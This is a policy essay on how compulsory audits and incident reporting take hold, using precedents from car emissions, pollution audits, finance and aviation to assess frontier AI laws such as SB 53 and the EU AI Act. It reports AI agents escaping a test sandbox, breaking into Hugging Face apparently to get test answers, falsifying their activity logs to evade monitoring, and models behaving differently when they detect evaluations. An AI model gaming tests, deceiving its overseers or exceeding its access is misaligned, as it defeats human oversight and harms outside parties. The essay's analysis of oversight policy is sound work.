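The least ambitious carmakers Wu describes still made cars safer for some people, but Volkswagen went much further in tailoring its cars to a test. In 2015 the EPA revealed that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software fully applied the nitrogen oxide controls during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted far more than the law allowed.

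Volkswagen's software could recognize the official emissions test because the test followed a fixed, published routine in a laboratory. Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by putting portable instruments on cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They did not need to know how the software worked, because it did not recognize their road measurements as a test.

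A strict rule can make this kind of cheating more attractive. In an economic model described in the Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, such a rule roughly triples the gain to a firm that games the test while its competitors comply honestly. Buyers can benefit too, even when the firm deceives them, because honest compliance would have left them with products they liked less. So when the harm falls on other people, regulators can't rely on customers to expose the cheating.

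### What separated real change from paper compliance?

New York required hospitals to train their staff and Ontario did not, which may explain part of the difference. Since nearly all of Ontario's hospitals ran some kind of programme anyway, the quality of training probably matters more than whether it takes place. Expertise also takes time to build. The carmakers that protected everyone had developed theirs in testing before 1994, and their competitors could not have acquired it in a few months, whatever the law required. A short lead time may therefore change practice at the most capable companies but produce only paper compliance at the rest.

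Freedom to adapt a procedure might also help, but the evidence for this is weak. New York set a minimum list of steps and let hospitals decide how to carry them out, according to *Recent advances in understanding and managing sepsis*. In Ontario, only 9 of the 92 hospitals that supplied their checklists had written their own, but Urbach and colleagues found that the type of checklist made little difference.

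Measuring outcomes seems more important. New York publicly identifies hospitals with more or fewer sepsis deaths than expected, so a hospital gains little from completing forms if its deaths don't fall. Ontario, by contrast, published how often hospitals said they used the checklist, which gave them an incentive to raise that number. Hospitals can distort outcome measures too. *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals* notes that a hospital's death rate depends partly on which patients it transfers elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues checked for this and found no increase in discharges to nursing homes and similar facilities.

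Outside checks make compliance harder to fake, provided the checker has no reason to overlook bad results. Scott, Balthrop and Miller report in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that the electronic log mandate reduced the worst violations of driving-hours rules by about 36% at first, and by more than 50% once regulators enforced it strictly. But enforcing one measure more strictly does not help with dangers it leaves out, such as speeding. Surprise checks under varied conditions are better suited to cheating like Volkswagen's, because a company can't tailor its response to conditions it doesn't know in advance. Similarly, crash tests with dummies of several sizes would have made it less useful for carmakers to design for only one kind of body.

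Developers can fit AI models to evaluations in the same ways, with or without meaning to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance. A model that behaved more safely whenever it detected a test could pass as Volkswagen's cars did, even if its developer had no intention of cheating. A developer could also train a model to do well on a known set of tests without making it safer elsewhere, much as some carmakers designed for one dummy. Regulators cannot rely on counting outcomes as New York does, since the severe accidents these laws aim to prevent should be too rare to count. They could instead let outside testers change the tests without notice and compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, much like testing a car on the road. That comparison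 could still miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

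## How quickly do compulsory audits take hold?

Outside testers might catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, but developers have little reason to invite testers who could embarrass them. A mandate requires developers to undergo audits, but it doesn't guarantee that the audits are useful. An auditor needs a standard to check the company against, the skill to apply it, access to the evidence and the freedom to report bad news without losing the client. Someone with power over the company must also read the report. Audits of large American companies' financial controls began a little over two years after Congress required them, largely because those companies already had auditors. In other cases, some of these conditions were missing, and mandates produced unreliable checks for a decade or more.

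### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

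Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Doing the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of them. Officials did not believe the reports, so they only skimmed them. Factory owners went to court to have the audit scheme scrapped, arguing that officials ignored the audits, but they lost.

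In 2009, the researchers and the state's pollution board randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different audit system for two years, while the rest kept the old one. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

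Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but repeat readings showed that 59% were. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, to about 5% of all readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

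The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, gives the fall as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most harshly. The estimate depends heavily on a few plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

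Auditors began reporting more pollution in the first season of the experiment. Researchers measured lower emissions at the plants in mid-2011, about two years after the start. The state took longer to change its own system. The pollution board approved changes in 2012, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, and in March 2015, 19 years after the audit mandate began, it introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state.

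Both groups of plants were already under the mandate, so the experiment does not compare compulsory audits with no audits. It does show that a mandate can produce very misleading reports when companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues tested their changes together, so they cannot say which mattered most, although reported pollution jumped just as the accuracy payments began. With or without the changes, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, some because they claimed the rule did not apply to them.

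Honest audits also need a regulator that acts on them. In the year before the study, Gujarat's pollution board had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants that went on to submit audits. If the board had never punished anyone, plants would have had much less reason to respond to accurate reports.

### Audits of American companies' financial controls

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, every year. It also requires the company's outside auditor to report on that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted rules for this in 2003. The SEC applied the requirement to larger companies, those with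 at least $75 million of publicly held shares, for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

The audits could start that soon because these companies already paid accounting firms to audit their financial statements, and those firms could check the controls as part of the same work. Congress had also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to write standards, inspect audit firms and discipline them. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that the board adopted its first standard for these audits in 2004. It replaced that standard in 2007, partly to remove procedures it considered unnecessary.

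Smaller companies never had to have their controls audited. The SEC repeatedly postponed their start date between 2003 and 2009. *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (SEC, 2009) changed the date in October 2009, shortly before the requirement was due to take effect for financial years ending from mid-December. In July 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. A small company that had prepared on time would have paid for an audit that the law never came to require, while competitors that waited saved the money. Refineries could likewise save money by delaying new equipment while the lead limits kept changing.

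Congress and the SEC have continued to narrow the mandate. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted companies with low revenue and less than $700 million of publicly held shares. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposes to keep the audits only for the largest category of company and to raise the threshold for that category, which is currently $700 million.

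The main argument for these exemptions is cost. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's resources. Researchers also testified to Congress that the audits may reduce innovation at young companies (House Financial Services Committee, 2025).

The benefit to investors is harder to show. GAO examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the exempt companies, 73% reported ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the companies whose controls had been audited. Chance could easily explain that gap in such a small sample. Small companies may also have weaker controls whether or not anyone audits them.

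Sarbanes-Oxley still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's original scheme did. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The oversight board's inspections probably make a dishonest audit riskier than it was in Gujarat, because the board may check the auditor's work, but the auditor still wants to keep the client.

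### Steamboat inspections

Congress required steamboat inspections before it had set standards for a safe steamboat. In April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed an inspection law that year. The law required inspectors to confirm that a boat's hull was sound and that its engines and boilers were safe, but it did not define "sound" or "safe." It also required "suitable" lifeboats and let each inspector decide what that meant.

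Local judges appointed the inspectors, though most judges knew little about boilers. The law barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as an inspector, which ruled out many of the people who understood them. As a result, some inspectors had doubtful qualifications, and what counted as safe varied from place to place.

In July 1852, the steamboat *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson River after racing a rival, killing at least 70 people. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress passed a much stronger steamboat law 33 days later, which listed the materials boilermakers could use and required inspectors to test boilers with pressurised water. It also set the number of lifeboats required and introduced licences for pilots and engineers.

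Steamboats became safer, but local officials still carried out the inspections and enforced the rules inconsistently. In April 1865, the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis while carrying more than 2,400 people, far above its capacity. More than 1,700 died. In 1871, Congress created a national inspection service whose inspectors all had to meet the same qualifications.

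This history is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Better engineering would have made boilers safer even without the law, and no comparable American steamboats were left uncovered by it. But the 1838 law shows that requiring independence can leave a regulator short of expertise when nearly everyone with the right knowledge works for the industry.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The requirement has applied since 5 July 2023 (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

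The auditor's main test is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool recommends 30% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 in the first six months, in a city of more than eight million people. The count doesn't show how many employers broke the law. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and if one has posted no audit, its website doesn't show whether it uses no automated tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

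To calculate a compliance rate, the city would need to know how many employers use covered tools. It could require every large employer to declare whether it uses one, so that inspectors could at least check for missing audits. Gujarat's pollution board had a similar problem because it had no definitive list of the plants that needed audits, but an inspector can see a factory more easily than hiring software.

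The penalties are also light. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), they start at $500 for a first violation. Later violations cost more, but the first penalty is almost certainly less than the cost of an audit. An employer that thinks the city is unlikely to investigate has little financial reason to comply, especially if the audit might reveal discrimination.

New York's rules on what auditors must calculate are more detailed than what Congress said about safe boilers in 1838. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits done under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data, the groups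 covered and the impact ratio itself. They work for an auditing company and developed software that helps employers comply, so they have a commercial interest in the law, but the problems they describe are plausible.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much broader task. They have to check whether the largest online platforms comply with the act, which takes far more judgement than calculating a ratio. An audit of a frontier AI developer would also take a lot of judgement.

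### Which AI laws require outside checks?

Legislators have repeatedly added outside checks to frontier AI bills and then removed them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tracks these changes up to June 2026. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a requirement for outside checks to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text. CSIS groups model evaluations with company audits, although an audit usually covers more.

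| Law, bill or code | Outside evaluation or audit |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 (bill) | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (bill) | Compulsory, but the bill is not close to passing |
| EU AI Act | Developers may evaluate models themselves or use outsiders |
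| EU code of practice | Compulsory for companies that sign, with two exceptions |

Illinois's law is the only American one in the table that requires outside checks, and its audits do not begin until 2028. It also places duties on the outside evaluators.

The EU code sets out in detail how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs it can skip an outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find an adequate expert. The second exception is understandable, because a legal requirement doesn't itself produce experts. But a company that wants to avoid scrutiny then benefits from a shortage of evaluators and has no reason to help end it. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping a list of evaluators they consider adequate, so that the company isn't the only judge of whether one is available.

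### Are there enough auditors?

There seems to be no reliable count of people qualified to audit a frontier developer, but we can roughly estimate how many the industry would need. In May 2026, CSIS used figures from the research group Epoch AI to count three models by xAI and OpenAI above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The true number is probably higher, since developers often don't publish how much computing power they use. Stelling and colleagues found 12 companies with published safety frameworks, so a dozen companies is a reasonable upper figure for a first estimate.

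If each of those companies needed one audit a year, and each audit took ten people six months, the whole industry would need about 60 full-time auditors. The staffing figures are guesses, and a thorough audit could easily take three times as many people. Even 180 auditors would be a small profession compared with corporate accounting, since almost 6,000 companies filed regular reports with the SEC in 2024.

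The harder problem is finding auditors who are both expert and independent. Many people who know how to train a frontier model have worked for a company that does, and some may still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. That would make audits more trustworthy but shrink the pool of auditors in the first few years, when it is smallest. Congress faced the same trade-off when it barred steamboat builders from inspecting steamboats. Auditing teams could partly ease this trade-off by pairing experienced auditors from other industries with a few technical specialists. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that organisations pool their experts.

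Some of Gujarat's solutions, such as assigning auditors at random, would be difficult to copy at this scale. In the experiment's first year, the researchers randomly assigned plants among 18 audit firms, so a plant could not easily predict which one it would get. If only four organisations could audit frontier developers, each company would have a one in four chance of keeping the same auditor the next year. Random assignment would still stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, but companies and auditors would soon know each other well.

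Paying auditors from a common fund would work with any number of firms. A regulator could charge each developer a fixed fee and pay the auditor itself, so that a harsh report would not cost the auditor money. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular arrangement, but they want governments and companies to explore alternatives urgently. They also propose standard contract terms to make it harder for developers to shop around for an auditor. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from an audit mandate, which is a reason to treat their view of how much auditing is needed with caution, although their proposals on independence would also restrict auditors.

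Repeating an auditor's work is harder with AI models than with factories. Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney or outlet within a couple of weeks and expect similar conditions, but an AI developer may change a model, or the software around it, in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings could become misleading within days or weeks, and they want developers to combine periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. A fair repeat check would also require the developer to keep a copy of the exact model the first auditor tested.

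Getting access to company information could slow the first audits even if enough auditors were available. An auditor may need to see how a company trained its model, how it allocates computing power and how its managers made safety decisions. Some of this material is legitimately confidential, since a leak could help competitors or attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Negotiating these terms separately for every audit would take time, which a regulator could save by publishing a standard agreement before the audit requirement takes effect.

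Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels for frontier AI in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the whole company. Starting low would let auditors gain experience on work that is already feasible, but companies and legislators may get used to the easier audit and resist a stricter one, as carmakers did when NHTSA tried to go beyond the braking pledge.

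The first version of an AI audit mandate will probably need correcting, so the speed of correction matters as much as the start date. The accounting oversight board replaced its audit standard after three years. Congress took 14 years to give steamboat inspectors a clear standard, and Gujarat took 19 to stop plants from choosing their auditors. The accounting board was faster partly because it could already rewrite the standard itself and had staff who inspected auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. If Illinois or another government set up such a body before 2028, the body could inspect the first audits and revise the standard without waiting for a new law.

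## How quickly does compulsory incident reporting produce reports?

An audit shows how a developer works at the time of the auditor's visit, so a government depends largely on the developer to report failures that happen between visits. A reporting duty can start as quickly as SB 53's did because it needs no new profession or technical standard. California's Office of Emergency Services now has an online portal where developers and the public can file reports in confidence, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

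The starting date and the deadline don't determine how many reports arrive. That number is the product of four quantities:

Reports = events × share detected × share covered by the rule × share of those reported

If 100 events occur, companies detect half of them, the rule covers half of those detected, and companies report half of those covered, the authority receives 12 or 13 reports. A shorter deadline makes those reports arrive sooner but doesn't increase their number.

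### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In the United States, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents. This duty is easy to enforce for accidents, because a crashed aircraft is hard to hide, but often only the crew knows about a near miss.

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. They told their company, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports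 and removing the names.

The FAA also generally waives fines and licence suspensions for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection, which excludes accidents and crimes, gives pilots a reason to report events that nobody else saw, which a penalty for silence could not easily do. But analysts can't treat the reports as a count of near misses, because pilots choose what to report and some file mainly to protect themselves.

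### Harm that hospitals missed

Medicare requires American hospitals to track harm to patients. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general published a review of how well they did this. Reviewers searched patients' medical records for harm caused by care, then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded each case. Every hospital had a system, but the systems missed most of the harm.

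The most common reason for not reporting an event was that staff did not think it was reportable. For example, they might have seen it as a known side effect or thought that no one had made an error. A shorter deadline would not have helped with these cases, but a list of specific events, which the inspector general recommended, might have. AI developers could have the same problem if their engineers come to see a model getting around a control as a normal part of testing.

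### Telling the people affected

In 2003, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when a security breach exposed their personal data. Other states followed at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) could compare states that had a law with states that did not. They found that the laws modestly reduced identity theft.

The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the researchers measured identity theft by consumers' complaints, and people notified of a breach may be more likely to detect a theft and complain. Still, much identity theft does not result from company breaches, and a notice helps only if the recipient acts on it.

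Breach notices go to people who can use them to protect themselves, and they embarrass the company, which gives it a reason to improve its security. Reports under SB 53 go to a state office and are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text in AGORA, so their value depends almost entirely on what officials do with them.

### Crashes of automated cars

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. The agency used a power it already had instead of writing a new rule, so the requirement took effect within weeks. It published the first data about a year later. After learning of a serious crash, companies had to report it within a day and send an update on the tenth day. They could report minor crashes of fully automated cars monthly. In 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day limit to five days and stopped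 requiring reports of some less serious crashes.

Tesla accounted for most of the driver-assistance crashes in the first data. It had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. Other carmakers often learned about a crash only if a customer told them. NHTSA warned against using the counts to compare companies, since a carmaker that learned of fewer of its crashes could look safer.

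A prompt report can leave out the most important fact. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later paid a penalty for the omission.

### Why more reports can mean better safety

Suppose 100 incidents happen at AI developers in one year. The developers detect 40% of them, the rule covers half of those, and the developers report half of the covered incidents, so the state receives 10 reports. The next year there are 80 incidents, but developers detect 70% of them. The rule still covers half of those, and developers now report three quarters of the covered incidents. The state receives 21 reports, more than twice as many as the year before, even though incidents fell by a fifth.

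Officials who treat a rising count of incident reports as bad news would penalise the developers that watch their models most closely. A falling count can be equally misleading if the regulator has narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, as NHTSA did in 2025. Counts of severe events that are hard to miss are more reliable, especially when officials compare them with how much people use the models.

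The best check is an independent search for unreported incidents, like the inspector general's search of medical records. Outsiders could search a sample of AI developers' logs of what models did during testing, but those logs are less trustworthy than medical records because a model may be able to alter them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

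The table compares the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53.

| Kind of incident | What the law requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights | Must result in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a risk defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No known harm on this scale |
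| Loss of control | Must cause death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | Must subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, and show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, though KQED reports that the exclusion covers it. Some of the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception meant to defeat monitoring. Whether the attack was reportable therefore seems to depend on whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer could plausibly argue that it did not, since the agents were trying to pass a test and hurt nobody, while a state official could plausibly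 answer that agents able to do this might cause far more damage next time.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* criticises this part of the definition because developers cannot judge it with confidence. It also notes that SB 53 covers only incidents involving models above a computing threshold, and that no public data shows whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack exceeded it.

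An Office of Emergency Services spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since an office that received hundreds of minor reports could miss the serious ones. But a threshold that excludes attacks AI agents launch on their own against another company also excludes early warnings that legislators need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If most of the law's categories apply only after someone is hurt, much of that evidence will arrive too late.

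Even if the attack had been reportable, the state might have learned little, because a report has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Follow-up reports are optional. OpenAI's voluntary account contained much more than this minimum, and the company let outside researchers investigate. But OpenAI controlled which questions they could ask. It limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

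### Would a shorter deadline have helped?

California usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but does not itself set a deadline in hours or days.

None of these limits does much to speed up detection. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Cutting California's limit from 15 days to 72 hours would save at most 12 days, and only after the developer had recognised a reportable incident. Better monitoring could have saved several weeks, though the activity in May may not have been serious enough to report by itself.

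A short deadline is most useful when other people can still act on the warning. Even 72 hours may be too long if a model is attacking other companies, but once the developer has stopped it, a fuller report after two weeks may be more useful than a sparse one after 72 hours. NHTSA's original order addressed both situations by requiring a quick first report and then an update.

### Silence after the first year

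Nobody outside the state government can easily tell how many reports California has received. The state must produce a yearly summary starting in January 2027, but the summary will combine incidents and leave out names. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with SB 53.

If the first summary shows no incidents, there may have been none, or developers may have missed them, the definition may have excluded them, or developers may have broken the law by not reporting them. Similarly, KQED notes that in July only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, but that other developers might have had incidents they kept quiet. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

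### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. LawAI's analysis shows that OpenAI's legal duty to do so was much less certain than it appears, so the report may not mean that the EU's law worked where California's failed.

The first difficulty is the definition of a serious incident. The AI Act lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of certain fundamental rights duties, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this list for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as a tool for sorting job applications, and did not adapt it when they added duties for general-purpose models. Only harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here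 appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report. SB 53 includes intangible property in its definition but sets the threshold for harm at $1 billion.

The Commission's guidelines are broader. They count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents, and one of their examples is a model copying itself out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a breach can count whether the model is the attacker or the victim. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to such a breach. Neither document binds the courts, but only the Commission enforces these duties, so a developer that ignores its interpretation takes a considerable risk.

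The breach also has to be serious. LawAI cites the scale of the attack, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and the controls they evaded. The act sets no threshold for either, so a smaller attack would be harder to classify.

Finally, the act may apply only to models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that was mainly responsible for the incident. But another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the act, and that OpenAI then had to include the internal model in its report. The duty to report would have been more doubtful if only unreleased models had been involved.

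LawAI's broad reading fits the purpose of the law, since a regulator can't supervise risks it doesn't know about. But OpenAI's report is weak evidence that the duty changed the company's behaviour. Hugging Face had already published news of the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret and had good reasons to cooperate. Less prominent incidents are a better test. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of them malicious. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

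The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The first question suggests that the Commission did not think the companies' reports had given it a complete count. Its power to ask such questions may prove as important as the reporting duty, because it can follow up on incidents that developers chose not to report. But it still depends on the companies' answers, and in an open letter, campaign groups and researchers urge the EU to build its own capacity to verify them.

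### Proposals to change SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also includes stronger protections to stop models from evading a developer's internal controls.

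This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. It would probably exclude a model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone else's confidential data. In the same week as the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed a roughly similar incident in which a model escaped and posted on a public website. Monitoring would also help developers detect a larger share of incidents, but they might not report more of them. OpenAI has an interest in a narrow definition, though it may also know better than legislators which events its staff can reliably detect.

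LawAI proposes a much broader duty. Developers would have to report theft of unreleased model weights, a model's evasion of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was harmed. These are observable events, so developers would not have to estimate catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold. The Office of Emergency Services could add new categories without legislation.

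LawAI's proposal would also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a broad reporting duty could otherwise reward developers who don't look for them. The state could demand records and testimony, and developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. These changes address the problem in the Cruise case, where a report arrived on time but omitted the most important fact.

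The main risk is too many reports. Models under test may often evade small controls, and if developers had to report every case, officials would need far more staff to find the important ones. Officials could reduce this load by requiring fast reports of attacks on outsiders and monthly summaries of escapes that harmed nobody. NHTSA's order made a similar distinction between serious and minor crashes.

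Governor Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September requesting a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example (Random Length News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which appeared two months later, include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Whistleblowers could reveal incidents that a company detected but did not report, so protecting more of them may produce more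 new information than the shorter deadline.

A 48-hour limit would work better with compulsory follow-up reports, because developers will know little after two days. Some protection for honest reporting would also help. The EU's code already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further by treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attacks, which could make other developers more reluctant to volunteer information.

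Full immunity would be hard to justify when a model has harmed another company. The FAA's compromise suggests a better rule, which would protect developers who promptly report escapes they contained but leave them liable for attacks on outsiders. This would encourage developers to report the near misses that outsiders are least likely to discover.

Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of the recommendations was law by early December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting". A wider definition could apply almost as soon as a new law took effect, but building a team able to investigate the reports would take longer.

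## How far did AI developers get under voluntary commitments?

Leading AI developers were publishing safety frameworks and testing their models for dangerous abilities before any law required it, which is the baseline for judging the AI mandates. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a framework had done so, only one of them in the previous nine months. Several leading companies have since weakened the most demanding promises in their frameworks. But voluntary action can be fast. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training within weeks after their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

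### Who published a safety framework, and when?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies jointly promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later.

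Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to state what level of risk the company considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

| Date | Companies with a published framework | Share of the eventual 20 signatories |
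|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | 5% |
| August 2024 | at least 3 | at least 15% |
| Mid-March 2025, a month after the deadline | 11 | 55% |
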